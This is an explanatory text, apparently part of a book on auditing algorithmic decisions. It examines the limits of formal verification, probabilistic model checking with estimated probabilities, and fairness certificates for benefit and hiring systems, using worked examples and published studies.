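Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms. The other ten, all from a tool called PeSCo, were false proofs, which are worse in an audit. Most of the experiments used 2024 versions of the tools, and some tools have improved since. AI-written proofs have also covered much larger programs, such as Signal's machine code, but those programs are ordinary software, not neural networks.

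### When rounding affects a decision

A vendor may reply that rounding errors are too small to affect anyone's benefits, and for ordinary networks the evidence mostly supports this. Murray searched around certified test images for three normally trained networks, using standard sizes of input change, and found no false certificates. The single-precision false certificates that Murray found in other tests involved input changes of about two millionths or less.

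*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared results across four types of GPU. For the kind of network used in language models, the measured rounding differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical worst case. Their system accepts an output if it lies within a measured tolerance, so different machines need not agree on every digit. The system added about 0.3 per cent to the response time of one language model. A similar check could help an auditor confirm that a supplier runs the agreed model, if the auditor has access to the model's weights.

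The effect of rounding depends on the precision. Near 0.70, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000006 apart in single precision and about 0.004 apart in the 16-bit format bfloat16. If a million scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single-precision gap would contain a score in only about one of every 17 such sets, while a bfloat16 gap would contain about 3,900 scores. In bfloat16, a score of 0.698 and the threshold of 0.70 both round to 0.69921875, so the system would flag the claim.

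Test results from normally trained networks are also weak evidence about a network that somebody has tampered with. Murray altered the weights of the same three networks, reducing their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The older certifier, which ignores rounding, then issued false certificates for at least 24, 204 and 370 test images respectively. The new method certified nothing on the altered networks. An agency that receives both the network and the proof from one vendor therefore has a reason to ask for a proof that covers rounding, even if accidental errors are unlikely.

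Simple rules can be more exposed to rounding errors than neural networks, because laws and forms use round numbers and many cases fall exactly on a limit. Suppose a supplement is available to people who work at most 70 per cent of full-time hours, and a claimant has three jobs at 10, 20 and 40 per cent. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 comes to about 0.7000000000000001, so the program refuses the supplement. If the form lists the same jobs in the order 10, 40 and 20 per cent, the sum equals the stored value of 0.7 and the program grants it. Storing the percentages as whole numbers avoids the error.

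## Probabilities estimated from limited records

The assumed-data premise is that the conditions a proof relies on hold in use. In the benefits example, these conditions have so far been statements such as "officers review every flagged file within 30 days". A claim about how often something goes wrong also relies on numbers that someone has to estimate from records.

An officer can examine a file properly and still suspend a household that is entitled to its payment, so no vendor can promise that this never happens. A vendor might instead state that the probability of a legitimate claim ending in a wrongful suspension is at most 0.1 per cent.

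### How a checker computes a probability

A transition system shows which steps are possible but not how likely they are. A Markov chain adds a probability to each arrow. The probabilities on the arrows out of a state add up to 1, and they depend only on that state, not on the steps that led to it. Probabilistic model checking is the formal verification of such models, with tools such as PRISM. A small chain is enough for a legitimate claim:

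```
               p                 q
Received ----------> Flagged ----------> Suspended
    |                   |
    | 1 - p             | 1 - q
    v                   v
   Paid                Paid
```

Here p is the probability that the system flags the claim, and q is the probability that an officer then wrongly confirms the flag. The vendor's claim becomes

P≤0.001 [F suspended]

meaning that the probability of reaching Suspended at some time is at most 0.001. To check this, the tool computes x(s), the probability of ever reaching Suspended from state s. It is 1 in Suspended and 0 in Paid. In the other states, it is the average of the values in the next states, weighted by the probabilities on the arrows:

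x(Flagged) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

x(Received) = p × x(Flagged) + (1 − p) × 0 = pq

If the chain has a loop, the same value appears on both sides of an equation, and the tool solves for it. *FACT* (Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson, 2016) gives the example of a program that calls an online service. A call times out with probability t. After a time-out, the program tries again with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives up. The probability f that it eventually gives up satisfies f = t(0.9 + 0.1f), so f = 0.9t / (1 − 0.1t). In the paper's data, 3,747 calls succeeded and 125 timed out, so t is about 3.2 per cent and f about 2.9 per cent.

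Such a solution is exact for the probabilities the tool receives, but those usually come from a sample. Suppose the agency has records of 20,000 legitimate claims, of which the system flagged 400. Auditors also sampled 60 officer reviews of flagged legitimate claims and found none in which the officer wrongly confirmed the flag. The observed frequencies, or point estimates, are 0.02 for p and 0 for q. The checker multiplies them and reports that wrongful suspension has probability zero. The arithmetic is correct, but setting q to 0 assumes that officers never make this mistake, which 60 reviews cannot establish.

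### Zero events in n cases

If officers wrongly confirm flags with probability q, and the reviews are independent, the chance of 60 reviews without an error is (1 − q)⁶⁰. For a q of 1 per cent this is about 55 per cent, so a clean sample would be unremarkable. For a q of 10 per cent it is about 0.2 per cent. The usual upper bound is the value of q at which a clean sample of n reviews would have a chance of only 5 per cent:

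(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 60, the bound is about 4.9 per cent. When n is large, the bound is roughly 3/n, which gives 5 per cent for 60 reviews. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n.

This is a one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound. If many auditors each drew a sample and calculated a bound this way, at least 95 per cent of their bounds would be at or above the true value.

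The bound for p, found in the same way, is about 2.2 per cent. At that value, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of 400 or fewer flags among 20,000 claims. To two decimal places, the two bounds are 2.17 and 4.87 per cent, and their product is about 0.11 per cent, or a little over 1,050 households per million legitimate claims. Each bound has at most a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the chance that either is too low is at most 10 per cent, and the joint confidence is at least 90 per cent.

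The vendor's limit of 0.1 per cent lies just below this bound, so the records neither support nor refute the claim. Four more clean reviews would bring the product below the limit. Joint confidence of 95 per cent requires 97.5 per cent confidence in each bound, for which the agency would need 80 clean reviews in total. One wrong confirmation among those 80 would raise the product to about 0.15 per cent.

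The chain greatly reduces the work. Without it, the auditors would have to follow about 3,000 random legitimate claims to the end and find no wrongful suspension to support an upper bound of 0.1 per cent (3/3,000). With it, they can combine easily collected records of flags with a small number of labour-intensive reviews. The saving is justified only if every wrongful suspension passes through a flag and an officer's review.

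### Confidence intervals for a whole model

The tool FACT, whose name stands for "formal verification with confidence intervals", extends this calculation to larger chains. It works in four steps:

1. It derives a formula for the property in terms of the unknown probabilities, such as pq.
2. It calculates intervals for the probabilities out of each state from the number of times each transition occurred. If the formula involves m states and the user wants an overall confidence of c, each state gets a confidence of c^(1/m). For two states and 95 per cent, that is about 97.5 per cent each.
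3. It finds the smallest and largest values of the formula when every probability stays within its interval and the probabilities out of each state add up to 1.
4. If the user wishes, it searches for a different division of the confidence among the states that makes the final interval narrower.

The multiplication in step 2 requires the estimates for different states to be statistically independent.

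*Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2015) tested a requirement that a website handle at least 2 per cent of requests without using its web server or file server. As in the benefits example, the formula was a product of two probabilities. The observed frequencies gave an estimate of about 3.2 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 1.95 to 4.61 per cent, so it did not establish whether the website met the requirement. Step 4 narrowed the interval to between 2.08 and 4.49 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the website did meet it.

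An auditor could object to that last step, because the proof behind the method covers only a division of confidence fixed in advance. Choosing the most favourable division after seeing the data can make an interval too narrow. It probably did no harm here, because the tool's intervals are very cautious. Ordinary intervals for the same counts would put the lower end at about 2.5 per cent. But when a result is this close to the limit, the auditor should ask for the division to be chosen before anyone collects the data.

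Point estimates can also make unsuitable designs look acceptable. In the same paper, engineers had to choose the interval at which devices in a wireless sensor network communicate, subject to two limits on energy use. Based on a point estimate from 1,000 observations, any interval from 6 to 20 seconds appeared to satisfy both limits. At 99 per cent confidence, only intervals from 8 to 14 seconds did.

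### Steering an aircraft from camera images

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied these methods to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller then determines whether the plane should turn.

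Nobody can write down a formal model of every image a camera might take. The researchers therefore replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, which they estimated from 11,108 images with known positions. They sorted the distances into five classes and the headings into three. For the headings, the counts were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as negative angle | Read as positive angle |
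|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Negative angle | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Positive angle | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. For example, the network recognises a straight heading with probability 4,748/7,035, or 67.5 per cent. The researchers combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the plane's movement. PRISM then computed the probability that the plane would leave the taxiway, or turn more than 35 degrees, within a given number of steps.

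They also added a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal values match patterns associated with errors. The system then takes another image, and aborts after ten rejections in a row. About 82 per cent of the images passed. On those, accuracy rose from 70 to 76 per cent for headings and from 62 to 66 per cent for positions. The calculated probabilities of both kinds of failure fell.

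Adding confidence intervals made the analysis much slower. PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds to analyse 30 steps with point estimates, whereas FACT, which computed the intervals, could not get beyond four steps in two hours. It got that far only because the researchers had removed every transition that never occurred in their data. In a smaller case that they could compute both ways, keeping those transitions changed the interval very little but increased the time from about 6 seconds to 141.

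That comparison is reassuring, but it covers only one property of the version without the guard. For one class of positions left of the centre line, the network placed the plane on the right in 4 of 2,693 images. It made this error in none of the 2,168 images that passed the guard, so the interval analysis treated the error as impossible. Under the zero-event rule, however, the true rate could be as high as 0.14 per cent. That is almost the same as the 0.15 per cent observed without the guard, so the data cannot show that the guard prevents this error.

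### Ranges on the arrows

An interval Markov model gives each arrow a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The checker uses the same weighted averages as before, but in each state it assigns the worst next state as much probability as the ranges allow. With the ranges from the benefits example, it sends 4.9 per cent of flagged claims to Suspended and the rest to Paid. A second calculation that favours the best next state gives the other end of the interval.

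Zero counts cause a problem here too. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) allows a range to start at zero only if it also ends there, because the checking algorithm needs a fixed set of arrows. An engineer with a range from 0 to 4.9 per cent would therefore have to replace the zero with a tiny positive number. Deleting the arrow instead would restore the false answer of zero.

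Cleaveland and colleagues studied a car that should brake automatically for a stationary obstacle. The car's object detector is more likely to notice an obstacle as the car gets closer, so its detection probability varies with distance. They built their model of the detector in three steps:

1. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. They calculated a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin. To reach an overall confidence of 1 − α with k bins, each interval needs a confidence of 1 − α/k. With 40 bins and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, that is 99.875 per cent per bin.
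3. They widened each interval to allow for changes within the bin. They fitted a smooth curve of detection probability against distance, took the difference between its highest and lowest values in the bin, and extended the interval by that amount at both ends.

The last step is necessary because the interval from step 2 covers only the average for the bin. A detector that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at the near edge and 50 per cent at the far edge might average 70 per cent, but for a car at the far edge it still succeeds only 50 per cent of the time. With narrower bins, the intervals need less widening in the last step, but each bin contains fewer observations, which makes the intervals from step 2 wider.

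The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11. In 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second, they collected 181,000 detection results. They then ran the full braking system 500 times from a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. The car crashed 330 times, so the 95 per cent interval for the collision probability was 62 to 70 per cent.

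The method's predicted range agreed with these crashes for every bin width. Without the widening, it agreed only for small bins. An older approach that used point estimates did not agree for any bin width. An auditor relying on the older approach would have accepted a wrong figure for a system that crashes two times out of three.

The guarantee depends on the fitted curve varying at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this largely held in their case studies and leave studying it theoretically to future work. Another of their tests showed that the curve can be wrong. When they used the curve's own confidence intervals as the model, the results were almost perfect for an artificial detector that followed such a curve exactly, but wrong for YOLO11 when the bins were small.

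### Missing routes and dependent records

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in sampling, but not for poor data coverage, where the records do not represent the cases, groups and events the system encounters in use. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman et al., 2025) describes a robot arm that fetches a coat for a person with restricted mobility. The arm's chance of success depends on the lighting and the position of the peg, so engineers need to measure that chance in conditions like those in the person's home. Similarly, an error rate measured at one benefits office may not apply to another.

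The chain for the benefits system also has no transition for the rule that suspends payment after 30 days without a review. If 5 per cent of flagged legitimate files wait that long, the rule alone suspends payment on 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 per cent of legitimate claims, or 1,000 per million. Estimating the probabilities from more reviews would narrow the interval, but the calculated bound would still omit these suspensions.

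Auditors can limit this error by replaying complete records through the model. If 20,000 randomly chosen records of legitimate claims contain no step that the model lacks, the zero-event rule limits the share of claims with such a step to about 150 per million. Adding that to the earlier bound gives about 1,200 per million, at a lower joint confidence of at least 85 per cent.

The zero-event rule also assumes independent cases. Suppose that three officers carried out the 60 reviews, 20 each. An officer who misunderstands a rule will tend to repeat the mistake, so 20 reviews by one officer are less informative than 20 by different officers. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

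1 + (k − 1)r

where k is the number of reviews per officer and r is the correlation between two reviews by the same officer. If r is 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, and the 60 reviews are worth about 12 or 13 independent ones. The bound on q rises from 4.9 to about 21 per cent, and the bound on wrongful suspensions to roughly 4,600 per million. If each officer always makes the mistake or never does, the auditors have in effect observed only three cases.

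The car's detector has the same problem on a larger scale. The 181,000 detection results came from 500 runs, about 360 per run, and neighbouring frames of one run look much alike, yet the intervals were calculated as if the results were independent. In the TaxiNet model, the chance of ten rejected images in a row is 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million, if each rejection is independent of the last, but mist on the lens could cause all ten.

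Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution that also describes the system's use. They also model errors in position and heading as independent of each other to keep the chain small, and note that a joint table would be more precise.

### Rare groups and unseen outcomes

An average can satisfy the vendor's limit while the system fails everyone in a small group. Suppose that 2 per cent of the flagged legitimate claims come from households with an unusual form of foreign income, and that officers wrongly suspend all of these claims but make no other mistakes. The overall probability of wrongful suspension is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent, well within the limit. The chance that 60 randomly chosen reviews include no such household is 0.98⁶⁰, about 30 per cent.

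An engineer can give each group its own states and probabilities, but then each group needs its own data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that q is at most 5 per cent in all of 20 groups at once, the auditors would need 117 clean reviews in each group, or 2,340 in total. Whether error rates differ between groups is also a question of fairness, and answering it requires a model of the whole population.

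The agency may also observe some outcomes for only some people. FACT requires counts from a period with a record of every transition out of the state in question. Appeal records don't meet this condition, because the agency often learns of a wrongful suspension only when the household appeals, and many households never do.

Suppose that officers suspended 500 claims last year, 40 households appealed, and 30 won. If the appeal decisions were right, 30 of those 40 suspensions were wrongful and 10 were not. Nobody has checked the other 460. The share of wrongful suspensions could therefore be anything from 6 per cent, if all 460 were correct, to 98 per cent, if none were. Ten years of similar records would leave the range just as wide.

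The agency could narrow the range by assuming, for example, that wronged households appeal half the time, but it could not confirm that from the records. It would do better to re-examine a random sample of the 460 suspensions that were not appealed. If it checked 60 and all were correct, the zero-event rule would put the number of wrongful suspensions among the 460 at no more than about 22. The range would then shrink to between 6 and about 10 per cent.

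Selection bias can also come from how the agency defines a legitimate claim. The agency must know which claims are legitimate to estimate both p and q. If it counts a claim as legitimate only when it eventually paid that claim, the data exclude any household that wrongly lost its payment and did not appeal. Every remaining claim ended in payment, so the observed rate of lasting wrongful suspensions is zero regardless of how many occurred.

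### Collecting data where it matters

Engineers can calculate which transitions contribute most to the uncertainty and collect more observations of those. In the benefits example, another 20,000 claim records with the same share of flags would lower the bound only from 0.106 to 0.103 per cent, whereas four more clean reviews would bring it below 0.1 per cent.

Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues automate this choice in *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2022). Their tool calculates the intervals and stops if they show whether the system meets its requirements. Otherwise, it divides the next part of the testing budget among the system's components. A component gets more if the result is more sensitive to its probabilities or if its tests cost less. In a simulated example with three online services for monitoring patients at home, the tool verified all three requirements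 at a cost of 55,000 units, compared with 125,000 when every service got an equal share of the budget.

Alasmari and colleagues show that no testing strategy can guarantee the lowest cost. Suppose a process needs two services, one of which never works. Testing only that one would be quickest, but nobody knows in advance which it is. Testing can also exhaust the budget without reaching a decision, especially if the true value is close to the limit.

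The tool's measure of sensitivity can lead it to neglect rare failures. It uses the observed frequencies to calculate how much the result would change with each probability. A path with two steps, of probabilities a and b, contributes ab to the result, so the sensitivity to a is b and the sensitivity to b is a. If tests have produced neither step so far, both frequencies are zero and so are both sensitivities. The tool would then allocate no tests to this path as long as other paths still needed data, although the path might be dangerous.

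In *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2017) start with a probability distribution over the unknown values, update it as data arrive, and calculate the probability that the system satisfies the requirement. To select each experiment, they choose the actions they expect to move this probability furthest from 50 per cent. In simulations, their method usually reached the right answer sooner than choosing actions at random.

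For the benefits records, a calculation of this kind gives the vendor's claim a probability of about 96 per cent if every value of p and q was equally likely at the start. The bounds from the same records left the claim undecided. These results are compatible because the two methods are used to answer different questions. However, the 96 per cent depends on the starting distribution, so an auditor should ask who chose it and why.

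Polgreen and colleagues also found that their results remained unreliable when the true value was near the edge of the acceptable range. At one such value, the error was larger with longer runs than with shorter ones. As data accumulate, the distribution narrows, so a small shift in its position can move most of it across the limit. A vendor whose true rate is 0.099 per cent may need an impractical number of reviews to prove that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

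If the agency recalculates an ordinary 95 per cent bound after every batch of reviews and stops as soon as the bound falls below the limit, the real confidence is lower than 95 per cent, because each recalculation is another chance of a lucky result. The agency can avoid this by fixing the number of reviews in advance or by using bounds designed for repeated checks.

Testers can call an online service thousands of times, but the agency cannot suspend households as an experiment. It can place test files with known answers among the officers' normal work, which yields observations of q without harming anyone. The files need to resemble real claims, including unusual ones, and officers must not be able to recognise them as tests. The files measure only the officers' decisions, so to find out whether a nightly job also stops payments, the agency would have to follow them through the payment system.

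## Fairness proofs and the population they assume

The vendor may also want to prove that the benefits system treats groups of claimants fairly. Group fairness compares how often different groups receive a favourable decision. Its simplest form, demographic parity, sets a lower limit on the ratio of two rates:

Pr[h(X) = 1 | X is in group B] / Pr[h(X) = 1 | X is in group A] ≥ 0.8

Here X is a randomly chosen person, h(X) = 1 means a favourable decision such as immediate payment, and B is the group that may be disadvantaged. The limit of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from hiring guidelines that US regulators published in 1978. Both probabilities depend on who applies, so proving or refuting the formula requires a population model, a probability distribution that represents the people the system will decide about.

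Individual fairness requires the same decision for people who are alike except for a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, use a version that also allows small differences in other attributes. For all x and x′ that differ in a protected attribute,

(|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every unprotected attribute i) ∧ confidence(x) > κ ⟹ h(x) = h(x′)

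Without the confidence threshold κ, a pair of people, one just above an income limit and one just below it, would count as a violation. Local robustness has the same problem near a boundary. The formula covers every possible pair of people, however rare, so it needs no population model.

A system can be fair to individuals in this sense and still fail demographic parity. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that hires applicants from top-five colleges and those with enough experience for their college's rank. The program never reads ethnicity, so changing an applicant's ethnicity alone cannot change the decision. In the accompanying population model, minority applicants attended colleges ranked five places lower on average. Under this model, the program hires about 19 per cent of other applicants and 9 per cent of minority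 applicants, a ratio of 0.48.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) considers individual fairness of this type insufficient, because a developer can satisfy it trivially by withholding the protected attribute. Demographic parity ignores whether people are entitled to the decision. Equal opportunity compares only qualified people, which in the benefits system means people with legitimate claims, and the agency often does not know which claims are legitimate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) states that some group definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once when the groups differ in how many people qualify. A vendor that claims to have proved fairness therefore has to name the definition it used.

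### How FairSquare and VeriFair reach a verdict

Albarghouthi's team built FairSquare, an early tool for proving group fairness. The user supplies the decision program and a population model, itself a small program that generates artificial people by drawing random numbers. FairSquare then works as follows:

1. It joins the two programs, so that the random draws determine both the person and the decision. In the hiring example there are three draws: ethnicity, college rank and years of experience.
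2. It describes the draws that lead to a given result, such as "minority applicant, hired", as a region in three-dimensional space. The probability of the result is the integral of the probability density over that region.
3. A solver finds boxes that fit inside the region without overlapping. The probability of a box is easy to calculate, because it is the product of one probability per draw. The sum over all the boxes is a lower bound.
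4. Boxes outside the region give an upper bound in the same way. The tool adds boxes until the bounds settle the question.

If the bounds put the minority hiring rate between 8 and 10 per cent and the other rate between 17 and 20 per cent, the ratio lies between 0.40 and 0.59. The tool can then report a violation without calculating either rate more precisely. The boxes also serve as a certificate, because an outsider can check that they lie in the right region and then add up their probabilities.

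This method is exact but slow. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) presents VeriFair, which instead generates random people from the population model, runs the decision program on each and counts the favourable decisions. After each batch, it calculates an interval for the ratio, using bounds designed for repeated checks, and stops when the whole interval lies above or below 0.8. It works without access to the program's code. It may never stop if the true ratio is exactly 0.8.

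In one test, VeriFair took 697 seconds to check a network with about 16 million parameters, whereas the largest network in FairSquare's tests had 37 parameters. The probability of a wrong verdict was at most 10⁻¹⁰. This bound can be so low because the population model can generate as many simulated people as the tool needs. The bound does not include the risk that the model misdescribes the claimants, which could be far larger.

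### What newer tools can verify

Boetius and colleagues also calculate bounds that hold with certainty, but they divide the space of inputs with techniques from the fastest neural-network verifiers. On the problems that both tools solved, their tool took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. In a harder test, they used US census data to check whether a network's predictions of who earns more than $50,000 a year satisfy demographic parity by sex. This took less than 30 minutes on a desktop computer with seven attributes per person, and more than an hour with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations. Most of these networks had only ten neurons, though the tool could handle 10,000 when there were four attributes. A claim form with 20 entries would probably be too large for this method, but not for sampling.

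Some recent work measures how widespread violations of individual fairness are. Zhao and colleagues measure this for tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and are popular for tabular data. An ensemble divides the possible inputs into a finite number of boxes and gives everyone in a box the same outcome. Their tool searches for pairs of boxes that contain similar people with different outcomes, and reports upper and lower bounds on the share of inputs affected.

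The share of inputs that violate a fairness property is a share of all possible inputs, not of real applicants. Suppose that a form accepts monthly incomes from 0 to 10,000 euros, and the system treats men and women differently only between 700 and 900 euros. Violations occur at 2 per cent of possible incomes, but perhaps 40 per cent of benefit claimants have incomes in that range. Anyone who reads the 2 per cent as a share of people implicitly assumes that all incomes are equally common.

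Developers can also build individual fairness in from the start. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes a training method that begins with a network already proved fair for every possible input. The proofs succeeded for the starting networks on all the datasets tested. With ordinary training in the same experiments, the share of cases that passed an empirical test of individual fairness ranged from 25.6 per cent on law school data to 96.8 per cent on census data.

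### One rule and two populations

Suppose the benefits system pays a claim at once if the claimant has at most one employer, and otherwise flags it for review. The vendor uses a population model based on national statistics to prove demographic parity by sex. An auditor repeats the proof with a model of the applicants at one office in a resort town where many women hold two seasonal jobs.

| Population model | Men paid at once | Women paid at once | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
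|---|---|---|---|---|
| National statistics | 90 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 81/90 = 0.90 | Passes |
| Applicants at one office | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60/90 = 0.67 | Fails |

The rule is the same in both rows, and both proofs are correct. The vendor could truthfully call the system "proved fair" even though women in the resort town were four times as likely as men to face a review (40 of 100 women against 10 of 100 men).

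Small changes to a population model can have the same effect. Bastani and colleagues illustrate VeriFair with a program that offers a job to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years of experience. In their population model, men average 15 years of experience and women 10, and the ratio of women's offer rate to men's is about 0.86. If women averaged eight years, the ratio would be about 0.75.

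The verdict also depends on which decision counts as favourable. Under the national model, the system flags 10 of 100 men and 19 of 100 women. The ratio of women's to men's immediate payment rates is 0.90, but women are almost twice as likely to be flagged. Both comparisons describe the same decisions, but the second matters more to an agency worried about the burden of reviews.

### Certificates for a range of populations

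A vendor could respond by proving that the system satisfies the four-fifths rule for every population within a stated distance of the national model. Suppose that up to 5 in 100 people of each sex may differ from the model. In the worst case, five more men and five fewer women receive immediate payment, and the ratio is 76/95, or exactly 0.80, so the proof holds. With 6 in 100, the worst case is 75/96, or about 0.78, and the proof fails. At the resort office, 21 in 100 women differ from the national model, so the proof does not apply there.

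Published methods use more refined distances. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the records of one population would have to change to match those of another. A small change to a record costs less than a large one. In the simplest version every record may move by up to a distance δ, so the only decisions that can change are those close to the system's decision boundary. The system is then certified if

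d + n/s ≤ t

where d is the measured difference between the two groups' rates, n is the share of people within δ of the boundary, s is the smaller group's share of the population, and t is the largest difference the auditor will accept.

Suppose d is 0.03, n is 0.01 and t is 0.15. If the groups are of equal size, the left-hand side is 0.03 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.05. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population, it is 0.13, because the few people near the boundary could all belong to that group. Doubling δ might double n, which would raise the result to 0.23, above t, and rule out the certificate. The vendor's choice of δ can therefore affect whether the system passes.

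The mathematics does not determine the right δ. The agency could measure the distance between its offices' data, or between data from past years, and require a radius larger than any of these distances. If two offices' data are 0.04 apart, a certificate with a radius of 0.01 around one does not cover the other. Future differences could still be larger than past ones. The units also matter, because a change of 100 euros counts as 0.1 if the vendor records income in thousands of euros and as 100 if in euros.

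Ehyaei and colleagues tested their method on a dataset of home-equity credit applications. They drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier, calculated the worst-case unfairness for a radius of 0.01, and repeated this 10,000 times. The worst case usually exceeded the unfairness measured on the full dataset, as the theory predicts. This is useful protection against an unlucky sample, because in their other experiments measured fairness varied widely between samples of 1,000, even with the same classifier. But the samples were drawn from the same dataset they were compared against, so the test does not show that a radius of 0.01 is enough for a later year or a different town.

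The method also holds fixed the size of each group and the share of each group with each correct outcome. If a new law entitled many more women to a benefit, the certificate would not cover the resulting population, however large δ was. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier method that can allow these shares to change. It uses the Hellinger distance instead and limits the classifier's error on populations in which every group has the same share of each correct outcome. If no such population lies within the chosen distance of the training data, the method gives no certificate. Two vendors could both advertise fairness "under distribution shift" but have proved it for different kinds of shift, so an auditor needs to know what may change as well as by how much.

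### Who should supply the population model

A vendor that writes its own population model can choose one that its system passes, perhaps without noticing. Albarghouthi and colleagues propose that a government agency publish a model, for example one built from census data, and that any organisation with a program for consequential decisions measure the program's fairness against that model. Competing vendors would then face the same test, and outsiders could recheck their certificates.

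A census describes residents, however, and people who claim a benefit or apply for a job may differ from them in the very attributes the system uses. A census may also lack some of those attributes, such as the number of payslips on a claim. The agency could therefore ask for two results, one for the public model and one for a model of its own applicants. If the system passes under only one model, the agency can look for the cause in the differences between the two.

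An auditor can test either model by generating a few thousand artificial people and comparing them with real records, checking combinations of attributes as well as averages. Even simple checks can expose errors. For example, about 2 per cent of the women in Bastani and colleagues' illustrative model have negative years of experience. This hardly matters in a teaching example, but a model used as audit evidence should not contain such people.

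Publishing the data behind a test can help a dishonest company pass it with a model that performs badly on other data. A company can use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that its model passes a test without revealing the model or its training data. A second technique, called a commitment, prevents the company from swapping the model afterwards. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published schemes of this kind and found six at least partly vulnerable to a dishonest company that knows the audit data in advance. In one demonstration, a model was certified as over 99 per cent accurate on the audit data, but its accuracy on fresh data from the same source was below 30 per cent. The paper demonstrated similar failures for fairness.

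The cryptography worked as designed in these cases. It guaranteed a result about a particular dataset, which the auditor mistook for a result about everyone the model would be used on. Luck and colleagues prove that the guarantee extends to that population, with a small margin of error, if the audit data are independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the auditor should draw fresh data after the company has committed to a model, and use them only once.

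A proof over a whole population model is less vulnerable to this problem because it covers every person the model can generate, not just a list of known cases. But a vendor that knows the model can still build a system that is fair to the model's artificial people and unfair to real people wherever the two differ.

The company under audit may also select the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro et al., 2025) studies audits in which the company hands over a sample of its records and the auditor calculates the four-fifths ratio from them. The ratio can be correct for the sample but misleading about the full data, and statistical tests of whether the sample is representative do not always detect this. The paper concludes that a supervisory authority needs access to the full dataset on request. Without that access, a valid certificate may rest on unrepresentative data,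 and neither the proof nor the certificate will show this.

### An audit of a public employment agency

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined a whole hiring process instead of a single model. Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform whose matching rules neither the agency nor the auditors could see. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022, and divided the process into seven stages:

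1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst chooses keywords and filters.
4. The analyst runs the search on TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a list of profiles.
6. The analyst draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

The audit compared selection rates between groups, both overall and within salary bands, sectors, types of contract and age groups. It also compared the candidates with the city's labour force.

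Overall, men and women were hired at similar rates. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 times that of men. Shortlisting rates were less even.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted (%) | Men shortlisted (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53 | 9.44 | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43 | 9.45 | 0.79 |
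| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74 | 8.12 | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12 | 11.74 | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00 | 11.87 | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly for better-paid and full-time jobs. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency also matched them with lower-paid vacancies than it did men. Spanish candidates reached a shortlist in 10.3 per cent of cases, compared with 5.8 per cent for candidates from other EU countries. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force, but the records contained none.

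Suppose TalentClue's developer had proved demographic parity for its search, using a population model fitted to the platform's records. The proof would cover only the fourth and fifth stages. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody records which filters they use, so a search could work exactly as proved and still exclude every woman because an analyst had filtered for men. Small disparities also multiply across stages. If women pass the search at 0.90 times the men's rate and the shortlisting at 0.85 times, each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is 0.765, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

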